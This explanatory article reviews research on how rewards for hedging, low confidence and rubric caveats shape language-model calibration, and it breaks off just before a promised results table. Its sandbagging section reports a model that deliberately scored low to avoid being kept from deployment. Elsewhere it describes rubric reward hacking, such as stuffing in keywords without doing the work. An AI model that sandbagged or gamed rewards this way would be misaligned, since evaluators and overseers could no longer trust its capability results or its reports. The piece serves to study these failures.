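# How rewarding expressed humility can train underconfidence and strategic modesty in AI systems

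## Confidence, calibration and modesty in language models

Expressed humility is any output that presents a large language model as less sure or less able. The model may state a probability of being right, soften a claim with "possibly" or "I may be wrong" (a hedge), decline to answer because of doubt (an abstention), or give its own work a low mark (a self-rating). Developers reward some of these outputs during training, partly because most models that researchers have measured are overconfident on average. But the reward depends on the model's words, which may not match its actual doubt. Training may therefore leave a model with accurate estimates of its own reliability, estimates that are too low, or a habit of staying silent or failing where it could have succeeded.

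Suppose a model that answers a certain kind of chemistry question correctly 90% of the time is asked which element has atomic number 74. It could answer "tungsten" and say it is 90% sure, or give the same answer and say it is 60% sure. It could say "I don't know". It could also deliberately give a wrong answer, "tantalum", and state a confidence of 0%.

The model's ability is the same in all four cases. Its success probability (p) is the true chance that its answer is right, which is 0.9 for an honest attempt at this question. Its verbalized confidence (q) is the probability of being right that it states in its output. The first reply gives a q of 0.9, the second gives 0.6, and the third gives none. The fourth gives a q of 0, which is accurate for the answer "tantalum" but misleading about the model's ability.

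Besides a model's ability and its reported confidence, researchers can measure its internal state, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. They mainly do this by looking at the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer, or by training a probe, a small classifier that uses the network's internal activations to predict whether the answer will be right. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on models that forecast news events, without changing the models themselves. For one of them, GLM-4.7-Flash, the gap between estimated and actual accuracy averaged 0.054 for the probe and 0.287 for the probabilities the model stated. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, because it was trained on nearly 12,000 sample answers already marked right or wrong and the model was not. Still, the network contained information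 about likely success that was missing from the model's text.

A model's internal confidence can also be wrong. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, asked 30 open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the probability each model gave its chosen option. Question by question, the correlation averaged only 0.135. They treat the internal probability as a proxy that is itself often wrong. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that the probabilities ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude stated were typically more accurate than those implied by repeatedly sampling their answers. So a low stated confidence next to a high internal one does not prove that a model is understating its confidence. Establishing that requires comparing its stated confidence with how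 often its answers are correct.

### Measuring confidence against the record

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right, so 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. It is overconfident when its stated confidence is higher than its accuracy, and underconfident when it is lower. These terms describe a set of answers and reveal little about any single one. They are also separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model that always says 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated.

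The two most common scores in the literature are the Brier score and the expected calibration error (ECE). The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong). ECE groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size. Lower is better for both. A third measure, AUROC, depends only on how answers rank by confidence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

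Suppose the model answers ten questions and gets nine right. Here are four ways it might report its confidence.

| Stated confidence | Average confidence minus accuracy | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100% on all ten | +0.10 | 0.100 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 60% on all ten | −0.30 | 0.180 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 60% on the nine right, 30% on the one wrong | −0.33 | 0.153 | 0.39 | 1.0 |

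In the last row, each of the nine right answers adds (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 to the Brier total, and the wrong one adds (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. The total is 1.53, so the Brier score, which is the average over ten answers, is 0.153. For the ECE, the nine answers at 60% are all right, a gap of 0.4, and the one at 30% is wrong, a gap of 0.3. Weighted by their share of the answers, the gaps average 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.39.

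This model ranks its answers perfectly but has the worst calibration error of the four. Someone who knew how it used the numbers could read "60%" as "right" and "30%" as "wrong" and always be correct, but a user who took them at face value would be badly misled. The model in the first row has the reverse problem: its ECE is zero, but its numbers don't indicate which answer is wrong. This problem also occurs in practice. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that included a Brier term. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. When they moved the trained model from an easier mathematics benchmark to a harder one, its success rate fell by 39.1% and its average confidence by only 9.7%. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language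 Models* (2026) reports a similar split between three confidence signals. Their ECEs all lay between 0.035 and 0.043, too close to tell apart, but a signal based on behavioral consensus had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence. Resolution is the part of the Brier score that reflects how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

ECE drops the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy, another weakness that matters a good deal for the study of underconfidence. An ECE of 0.30 could come from a model with 60% stated confidence and 90% accuracy, or the reverse. The second column of the table distinguishes the two cases, but many published results omit it. ECE also depends on how the analyst groups the answers. Putting all ten answers of the last row into a single group lowers its ECE from 0.39 to 0.33.

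The Brier score avoids some of this because it is a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring confidence under which stating the true probability earns the best expected score. For an answer with success probability p and stated confidence q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The second term is zero only when q equals p. With p at 0.9, an honest "90%" has an expected score of 0.09 and "60%" has 0.18, which matches the table. The first term is zero when p is 0 or 1, so the tantalum answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score of zero, better than the expected score of the honest tungsten answer. The rule rewards honest confidence in whatever answer the model gives, but by itself it doesn't reward the model for giving a good answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) raised this concern in *Beyond Binary Rewards* when they added a Brier term to a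 training reward, and they kept a separate reward for correctness.

The calibration of current models is only partly known. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 frontier models to state their confidence as probabilities. The best Brier score was 0.103, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than the benchmark's calibrated-random baseline. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in developers' public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

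### How training turns a reward into a habit

In reinforcement learning, the model generates several answers to a prompt, a scorer gives each one a number (the reward), and the training algorithm makes answers with above-average scores more probable and the others less so. For mathematics, the scorer can be a program that checks the result. For open-ended text, it is usually a reward model, which is a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which they would prefer, or an LLM judge, which is a language model that follows written grading instructions. Both only approximate what the developer wants, so optimizing hard for their scores can raise the scores while making the answers worse. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists hedging, self-doubt and over-refusal among the signs of this in early chat models. The usual safeguard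 is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) penalty, which lowers the reward by an amount that grows as the model's output probabilities drift from those of the starting model. According to Lambert, many developers of reasoning models now leave it out.

A small bias in the scorer can have a large effect. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy multiplies the starting probability of each output by exp(reward/β) and then rescales. If a judge gives hedged answers 0.1 more reward than equally good plain ones, and the starting model hedges 10% of the time, the optimal policy hedges 23% of the time with β at 0.1 and 94% of the time with β at 0.02. The calculation is the same whether or not the hedges are warranted. These numbers are invented to show the tendency of such a reward and do not describe any deployed model. The general point has some support, however. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting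 Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise, and attributes the problem to training that raises the bias part.

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the model already sometimes produces. Wang and colleagues prove that the strength of the training update on any confidence value is proportional to how often the model samples that value. In the three models they examined, fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%, so if training rewarded low confidence, there would at first be few such responses to reinforce.

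Developers still have a good reason to want humility. The standard reward in reasoning training is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0, so the reward always favors guessing. Kalai and colleagues have made the same criticism of benchmarks. The standard reward also gives a lucky guess the same score a sound derivation gets. Mehul Damani told MIT EECS, in *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, that this training gives a model "no incentive to express uncertainty". Rewarding calibrated confidence or abstention is an attempt to fix these problems.

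### Four kinds of low showing

Underconfidence means that a model answers as well as it can but states too little confidence in its answers. Over-abstention means that it declines questions it would mostly get right, which lowers its coverage, the share of questions it answers. These two problems need not occur together. In the experiments of *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models' stated confidence stayed as informative as before when penalties for wrong answers rose, but the models failed to use it in deciding when to abstain.

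The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes sandbagging as strategic underperformance during evaluations. Strategic modesty is broader. It means claiming or showing less ability than one has because appearing less able is expected to bring some benefit. A deliberately failed test can be an example, and so can a low self-rating from a model that then does the work well. Strategic modesty is distinguished by its cause, which can't be identified from the words alone. The same "60% sure" may be a habit left over from training or a response to an incentive.

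The immediate effect on users is wasted or misplaced checking. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that people tend to act on a wrong answer that sounds confident and double-check a right one that sounds hesitant. Someone who verifies every answer below 80% confidence would verify all ten answers from the model that always reports 60%, even though nine are correct. If the model hedges on every reply, its hedges soon become uninformative. The consequences are more direct in automated systems, where a confidence number may determine whether the software acts, requests human input or stops.

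Underconfidence, abstention and deliberate wrong answers affect capability tests differently. A model that can answer 90% of questions correctly would score 90 on a 100-question test even if it understated its confidence, because the test counts only correct answers. If it abstained on 30 typical questions, it would score 63, but the blanks would be visible and its accuracy on the other 70 would still be 90%. If it deliberately answered those 30 wrong, it would also score 63, but the result would look like ignorance. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) treats distinguishing sandbagging from genuine incompetence as essential for trustworthy evaluation.

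Developers and governments test models for dangerous capabilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) notes that the results are widely used to trigger safety plans, so a model that hides an ability may never set off the precautions meant for it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that models could have an incentive to score low, because high scores in areas such as biosynthesis or cyberattack may bring scrutiny, retraining or withdrawal from deployment. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that scoring above 50% would keep it from being deployed. The model did worse than it did without that warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Because the researchers supplied both the goal and the threat, the result shows that a model can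 lower its score when doing so serves its goal, but not how often one would do so unprompted.

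## Which kinds of feedback reward humble wording and which punish it

Feedback from people choosing between two answers has mostly favored confident wording, and models trained on it are overconfident on average. Feedback based on a written checklist can reward humble wording instead, because the checklist may include points for a caveat or for advice to see a professional. A model trained on both can sound modest and still be too sure of its answers.

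### Preference training favors confident answers

Zhou and colleagues studied human preference data in 2024 and found that annotators were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. Reward models learn from such preferences, and in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models have the same bias. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is better than the other, and added a line to each answer stating a confidence from 0 to 10.

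One test compared copies of the same answer that differed only in an added line giving a high or low confidence score. When the answer was the better one of its pair, a reward model called ArmoRM scored the high-confidence copy higher in 2,884 of 2,973 cases. When the answer was the worse one, the high-confidence copy still scored higher in 2,598 of 2,972 cases. Another test put a low confidence score on the better answer and a high one on the worse answer. ArmoRM then ranked the better answer first only 41% of the time, down from 92% without the added lines. The bias was weaker in a second model, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, which favored the high-confidence copy in about 60% of cases.

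Newer reward models still penalize hedging. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A good scorer would rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. All five tended to score plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy at picking a right answer over a wrong one also fell, by 22.6% on average, when the right answer was hedged. A model trained on these scores would lose reward for hedging even when it had good reason to hedge.

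Both groups tried to repair the bias. Fein and colleagues found the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates hedged answers from plain ones, and removed it before the model computed its score. The models then favored plain answers on questions where they had ranked the right answer first, and hedged answers where they had not. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The effect of a similar correction for the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence depended on its strength. In the reward model Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation between the label the model scored highest and whether it had picked the right answer rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at full strength, but fell to 0.01 at one and a half times that strength.

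This kind of repair can overcorrect. Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models trained not to favor long answers penalized length so much that they sometimes scored short wrong answers above long right ones.

One of the repairs by Leng and colleagues changes the reward during training:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5).

One training method scores each answer with its confidence line removed, then compares that score with a running average of recent scores. An answer that scores above the average gets a higher reward for stating high confidence, and one below the average gets a higher reward for stating low confidence. The method reduced calibration error compared with standard training, but training with its reward formula could also cause underconfidence. The adjustment is linear in stated confidence, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the reward is always highest at 0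 or 1 and never at 0.7. The threshold is also the average score rather than correctness, so a model that is right 90% of the time would still get a higher reward for stating low confidence in right answers that score below average. Both problems are inferences from the formula rather than findings about the trained models.

### What models do after training

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after instruction tuning, the stage of training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but also raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in chat format added another 2.7 points to ECE. These figures are based on the probabilities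 the models assigned to each option.

ECE counts overconfidence and underconfidence alike, so the evidence that the models were overconfident comes from a second test, in which the researchers asked each model how confident it was in each of the four options in turn. Only one option in four is right, so underconfidence alone could produce an ECE of at most 0.25, which a model would get by always saying 0%. The tuned models in chat format had ECEs between 0.41 and 0.71 for stated percentages, so overconfidence must account for a good part of the error.

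Models also stated higher confidence, by 18 percentage points on average, when an identical answer was moved from the user's message to their own reply. This suggests that presenting the model's answer as if the user had written it, when asking for a confidence number, could be a fix that needs no retraining. The comparison between base and tuned models combines all stages of post-training, so it can't show how much of the damage comes from reward models.

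In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied the hedges that models add without prompting. They gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and one missing a key reference, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of the incomplete questions and answered the rest.

Hedges appeared in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, so they only weakly distinguished the two (an AUROC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance). The share of wrong answers with a hedge ranged from 17.5% for Nemotron 3 Super to 39.2% for Gemma 4 31B. Removing the reference raised the error rate among attempted answers from 39.1% to 52.0%, but the share of wrong answers with a hedge rose only from 22.3% to 27.3%, which could be chance. The system prompt asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged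 hedging, and the researchers had turned reasoning off or to its lowest setting. Other settings might produce more hedges.

These two studies describe how released models behave, and both found that the models express too little doubt on average. The models could still be underconfident on easy questions.

### How checklists and principles pay for caveats

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for judging the answer to a particular prompt. During training, an LLM judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets.

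Many rubric items reward humble wording. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, sorted 12,956 rubric items for 500 prompts by what the judge had to check. Items that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, carried 8.4%, and items that required the judge to verify correctness carried 3.6%. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics, disclaimers carried 18.6% of the weight. Advice to see a doctor presents the model as less able than a doctor, but it doesn't necessarily express doubt about the answer.

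Written principles work in a similar way but apply to every prompt. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model compares answers against a fixed list of principles, and its choices become the training signal. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) reports that the method's developers saw too much optimization lead to boilerplate and overly harsh responses. The survey also describes models that repeat a rubric's keywords, for example by writing "I have ensured safety", without doing the work. It lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the production models whose developers report using rubric-like criteria. The public documentation is partial, so it's unclear how many of the caveats in deployed models' answers come from training on such criteria.

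A rubric that checks only whether a caveat is present can teach a model to add it to every answer. Suppose a model ends a quarter of its medical answers with "please consult a doctor". Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, takes the rewards for the answers to each prompt, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. It then uses the results to make each answer more or less likely.

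Suppose eight sampled answers are equally good, except that two contain a caveat worth 8% of the rubric. If the six plain answers score 0.40, the two with the caveat score 0.48. After standardization, the plain answers get −0.58 and the others +1.73. A caveat worth 1% would produce the same standardized scores, because the item's weight has no effect on them when the answers tie on everything else. In real training they rarely tie, so the weight does matter, but a small item can still have a large effect when it is the main difference between the answers.

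The caveat is also easy to add. The model must know a specific fact to satisfy an item that requires it, but one stock sentence satisfies a disclaimer item on almost any medical question. The model doesn't see the rubric while it answers, so it can't tell which prompts include the disclaimer item. If half of them do, and no item on the others penalizes a needless caveat, always adding the sentence raises the average reward by 0.04, whether or not the answers are doubtful. Eventually all eight answers contain the caveat. The item then no longer distinguishes between them, so training stops reinforcing the habit but doesn't remove it.

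This example uses invented numbers to show what such a reward tends to do. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process for generic rubric items, such as "well-organized", that recur across prompts. Once a model finds a template that satisfies one of these items, training reinforces the template on every prompt that has the item.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

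Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, with GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They favored the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but favored the original on 78.4% without it. The same three models judged both times, so the reversal comes from the change in criteria. Overall quality fell by 2.26 points on a seven-point scale when the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, compared with 0.95 points for GPT-OSS-120B in the same evaluation.

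With training, the share of disclaimer items the model met rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, the largest gain of any category. After weighting, this gain accounted for about 2.9 points of the 13.5-point rise in the total rubric score, or roughly a fifth. Most of the rest came from items that required facts.

The loss of quality has more to do with length and content. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average. On the seven-point scale, ratings from the judges without the rubric fell by 2.91 points for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness, but rose by 1.07 for completeness. The safety rating fell slightly, from 5.76 to 5.61, even though the model met more than twice as many disclaimer items. Disclaimers take up space, and answers to the same prompt tended to be longer at the points in training when they met more of these items. But Mahmoud and colleagues did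 not train a version without disclaimer items, so their results can't show exactly how much of the harm hedging caused.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a larger reversal in Qwen3-4B's medical answers, which it scored for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's own detailed checklists, the kind of score the training reward optimizes. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and training did not include, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0.

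In one answer about an emergency, the advice to call 911 first appeared after 2,165 characters. A check that only looks for whether a referral is present can give it full credit, although advice that late is of little use in an emergency. To see which changes affected the reward, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

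The study did not measure hedging separately in these medical results, but its results on science questions offer a clue, because one of the four scoring criteria there was whether answers separated supported claims from uncertain ones. In one set of comparisons, the average pass rate across the four criteria fell by 12 to 13 points, or 48 to 52 points in total. The rate fell by 35 to 36 points for avoiding needless or repeated material and by 14 to 18 for adapting to the user's situation, and it rose by 1 for answering the main request. By subtraction, the rate for separating supported claims from uncertain ones moved by no more than about five points in either direction. So the harm in science came almost entirely from needless content and poor fit to the user's situation. The medical results may differ, since medical rubrics require more caveats.

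### Repairs for rubric training

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to adding up points, which lets a model make up for a missed decision with easy extras. Mahmoud and colleagues attribute it to rubrics that leave out important faults. The medical results for Qwen3-4B give some support to both explanations.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
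|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Checklist with points added up | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Checklist, response limit halved | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Checklist, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Checklist plus one item for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
| Same items in groups, all of which must hold | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
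| Rewritten groups with conditions for failure | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| Rewritten groups plus the item for appropriateness | 43.1 | 35.3 | 9,200 |

Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but barely improved them, so length by itself wasn't the cause. The KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, restored most of the appropriateness, but mainly by preventing the model from learning much. Grouping the items helped, even though their wording stayed the same. Once grouped, a caveat earns credit only if the answer also meets the other items in its group. Adding one item that checks whether the answer stays in scope and suits the user helped about as much. Combining these two changes worked best, but the model's appropriateness still remained well below its starting level.

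Yang and colleagues removed a random part of an otherwise unchanged rubric at each training step. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to track the trained model's quality on benchmarks outside the training data. When they trained with the full rubric, the stronger judge's score on difficult medical questions peaked at 31.2% and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising.

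On medical questions, the stronger judge's score late in training averaged 28.2% with the original rubric, 29.2% with about 30% of the rubric items removed, and 30.1% with about 50% removed. The corresponding scores on science questions were 50.4%, 56.8% and 57.4%. Removing 60% of the items made the medical score slightly worse than with the original rubric, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained. Giving more weight to the items that best distinguished between answers also lowered the medical score, to 27.0%.

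Duplicate items weaken this method. If two items reward a disclaimer and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped items with similar wording and kept or removed each group as a unit, which raises that figure to 50%. Grouping further improved the stronger judge's scores in both subjects and at every model size.

Random removal is probably only a partial fix for caveats. The best scores during training were nearly the same with and without it (31.5% and 31.2% on the medical questions), so its main effect was to slow the later decline. The paper's analysis also shows that removal makes the push toward each item noisier but leaves the average push unchanged, apart from a scale factor that standardization cancels. A caveat that earned reward before would therefore still earn it on average. To change this, a rubric would need to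 penalize needless caveats or reward caveats only when the answer is doubtful. Mahmoud and colleagues propose adding items that penalize specific faults, but have not tested this.

### Humble in style, overconfident in substance

When feedback rewards hedged wording whether or not the model is unsure, a hedge stops being a sign of doubt. Results from Sadi and colleagues illustrate the information that could be lost. Across both versions of their questions, about 44% of attempted answers were wrong, compared with 64% of hedged answers, so a hedge gave the reader some warning.

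If training adds a hedge to half of the previously unhedged answers, regardless of whether they are right, about 47% of hedged answers will be wrong, barely more than the overall rate. If training adds a hedge to every answer, the figure falls to the overall rate of 44%, and the hedge no longer helps readers tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. In both cases, training changes only the wording, not the model's answers or knowledge.

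Such training may also leave the model's confidence numbers unchanged. A model could begin every reply with "I may be wrong", end it with advice to consult a professional, and still be overconfident by 35 points, stating 95% confidence in answers that are right 60% of the time. None of the rubric experiments measured stated confidence, so they don't show this combination. The nearest evidence is from Mahmoud and colleagues, whose model met more than twice as many disclaimer items after training, while its rating for factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00.

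## How a bonus for low confidence lowers the reported number

A reward for humble wording need not change a model's confidence numbers, but a reward for low numbers acts on them directly. Under the Brier score, a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability of being correct. Adding a bonus for low confidence moves the best report below that probability, so a model that learned the reward perfectly would be underconfident. This follows from the algebra of the reward and doesn't establish whether any deployed model has learned to underreport its confidence.

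### Adding a humility bonus to the Brier score

Suppose the reward is minus the Brier score plus a humility bonus of b(1 − q), where q is the stated confidence and b sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is b at 0% confidence and nothing at 100%, whether or not the answer is right. For an answer with success probability p, the expected reward is

−p(1 − p) − (q − p)² + b(1 − q).

The first term doesn't depend on q. As q rises, the rest changes at a rate of −2(q − p) − b, which is zero when

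q = p − b/2.

Confidence can't be negative, so if b/2 is larger than p, the best report is 0. With b at 0.2, the model should report 80% for an answer with a 90% chance of being right, and 40% for one with a 50% chance. For an answer with a 5% chance, the formula gives −5%, so the model should report 0%. A separate reward for correctness, like the one Damani and colleagues used, doesn't change the best number for a given answer, because that reward doesn't depend on q. The bonus may still affect how much effort it is worth putting into finding a right answer.

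Above the floor, every number falls by the same amount, so the ranking of answers doesn't change, and a user who knows b can add b/2 back to recover the true probability. Without that correction, software that acts only on answers with at least 80% confidence, for example, would hold back every answer with a true chance between 80% and 90%. At the floor, even a user who knows b can't recover the true probability, because answers with a 2% and a 9% chance of being right are both reported as 0%. A larger bonus widens the range of probabilities reported as 0%. With b at 1, the model should report 0% for anything below an even chance and only 50% for a certainty.

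The incentive to understate is small, however. Compared with an honest report, the highest-scoring report loses (b/2)² on the Brier score and gains b²/2 from the bonus, for a net gain of b²/4. With b at 0.2, this is 0.01 per answer. Because training is noisy, a model could take a long time to learn from such a small difference. The formula therefore gives the direction in which the bonus pushes the reported number, but not necessarily the number a trained model will report.

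The formula also covers a reward for sounding sure, which makes b negative. The reward models that scored high-confidence copies of the same answer above low-confidence ones had this bias. If b is −0.2, the best report for an answer that is 80% likely to be correct is 90%. A humility bonus of the right size could cancel the bias, but only if the developer knew how large the bias was and the bias grew steadily with stated confidence.

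The size of the shift depends on the scoring rule. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a logarithmic rule, which is also proper and gives log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. They generated each answer first and trained only the confidence number that followed, so the model couldn't raise its reward by changing the answer. Their reward has no humility bonus. Adding b(1 − q) to the basic logarithmic rule would make the best report satisfy p − q = bq(1 − q), so the shift would be largest in the middle of the scale and disappear at the ends.

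### Charging more for confident errors

A developer might instead penalize overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence, since a confident wrong answer can do more harm than a timid right one. Suppose a right answer costs (1 − q)² and a wrong one costs w times q². The expected cost is p(1 − q)² + w(1 − p)q², and the report that minimizes it is

q = p / (p + w(1 − p)).

This is the same as dividing the odds of being right by w. If w is 3, odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so the model should report a true 90% as 75%. Even odds become 1 to 3, so it should report a true 50% as 25%. The table compares this reward with the two kinds of bonus.

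| True chance of being right | Best report, Brier score with b = 0.2 | Best report, logarithmic rule with b = 0.2 | Best report, wrong answers cost three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 88% | 75% |
| 50% | 40% | 45% | 25% |
| 5% | 0% | 4% | 2% |

Unequal penalties preserve the ranking of answers across the whole scale, and a user who knows w can undo the distortion by multiplying the reported odds by w. But the distortion can be large. When w is 3, the best report for any answer with a true chance of being right between 50% and 75% is below 50%, so a user who takes the report at face value will mistake a probably correct answer for a probably incorrect one.

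A bonus for low confidence can also make users count the same risk twice. Suppose an error harms a user three times as much as a right answer helps, so acting is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%. If the model has already reduced the odds by the same factor of three, it reports 75% when the true chance is 90%. The user would then reject every answer with a true chance between 75% and 90%, even though each was worth acting on.

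### How an honest rule can still lean

A reward can penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence and still make the true probability the best number to report. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the condition it must meet in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. As the reported confidence q rises, the reward for a right answer must rise and the reward for a wrong one must fall, at rates in the ratio (1 − q) to q. At 75% confidence, the wrong-answer reward must fall three times as fast as the right-answer reward rises. Tripling only the penalty for wrong answers breaks this ratio, but increasing both rates by the same factor at high confidence keeps it and penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence.

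One rule that does this, the Brier-log hybrid, gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The expected reward is q + (1 − p)ln(1 − q), which is highest when q equals p. Tan and colleagues place the hybrid at the underconfident end of a spectrum of eight rewards, with the standard correctness-only reward at the other end. The Overconfidence-k rules are next to the correctness-only reward. They penalize understatement more than overstatement, and a larger k puts a rule closer to that end. The Brier score, combined with a reward for correctness, is in the middle because it treats both errors equally. The Underconfidence-k rules are between the Brier score and the hybrid, and a larger k means a stronger lean toward low numbers.

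A model's expected losses from misreporting its confidence show the lean toward lower numbers. These losses come from each reward's formula and assume an answer with a true 70% chance of being right.

| Reward | Loss from reporting 90% | Loss from reporting 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| Overconfidence-1 | 0.028 | 0.033 |
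| Brier plus correctness | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-1 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

A perfect learner would report 70% under every reward except the first, which gives it no reason to prefer any number. The lean matters for a model that can't hit its target exactly. Suppose a model's stated confidence lands 20 points above its target half the time and 20 points below it the other half. Under the Brier score, it should still aim for 70%. Under the hybrid, it should aim for 60%, because aiming for 70% would sometimes produce a report of 90%, which the hybrid penalizes heavily. Its reports would then average 10 points below its accuracy, although the rule is proper.

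The lean comes from errors in the number a model reports, or from training that stops early. Tan and colleagues describe it as an incentive for a model that is unsure of its own chance p of being right, which is slightly off, because doubt about p doesn't itself create a reason to lean. The expected reward is linear in p, so a model that thinks p is equally likely to be 60% or 80% does best by reporting 70% under any of the proper rules.

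The logarithmic rule that Bani-Harouni and colleagues used penalizes an error toward either end of the scale more than an equal error toward the middle. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, reporting 90% lowers the expected score by 0.154 compared with reporting 70%, while reporting 50% lowers it by 0.082. If the chance is 30%, reporting 10% or 50% lowers the expected score by the same two amounts, respectively. An imprecise learner would therefore tend to understate its confidence in answers that are probably right and overstate it in answers that are probably wrong.

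### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues trained three small models with these rewards: Qwen 2.5 (3B), Qwen 3 (4B) and Gemma 4 (E2B). The tasks were mathematics problems and HotpotQA, a set of reading questions that each come with ten passages, two of them relevant. In a modified version, the researchers removed two passages from each question, so some questions lacked one or both relevant passages.

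The main measure was calibration bias, accuracy minus average confidence, so a negative value means overconfidence and a positive value means underconfidence. The table gives the results in percentage points for four of the seven combinations of model and task.

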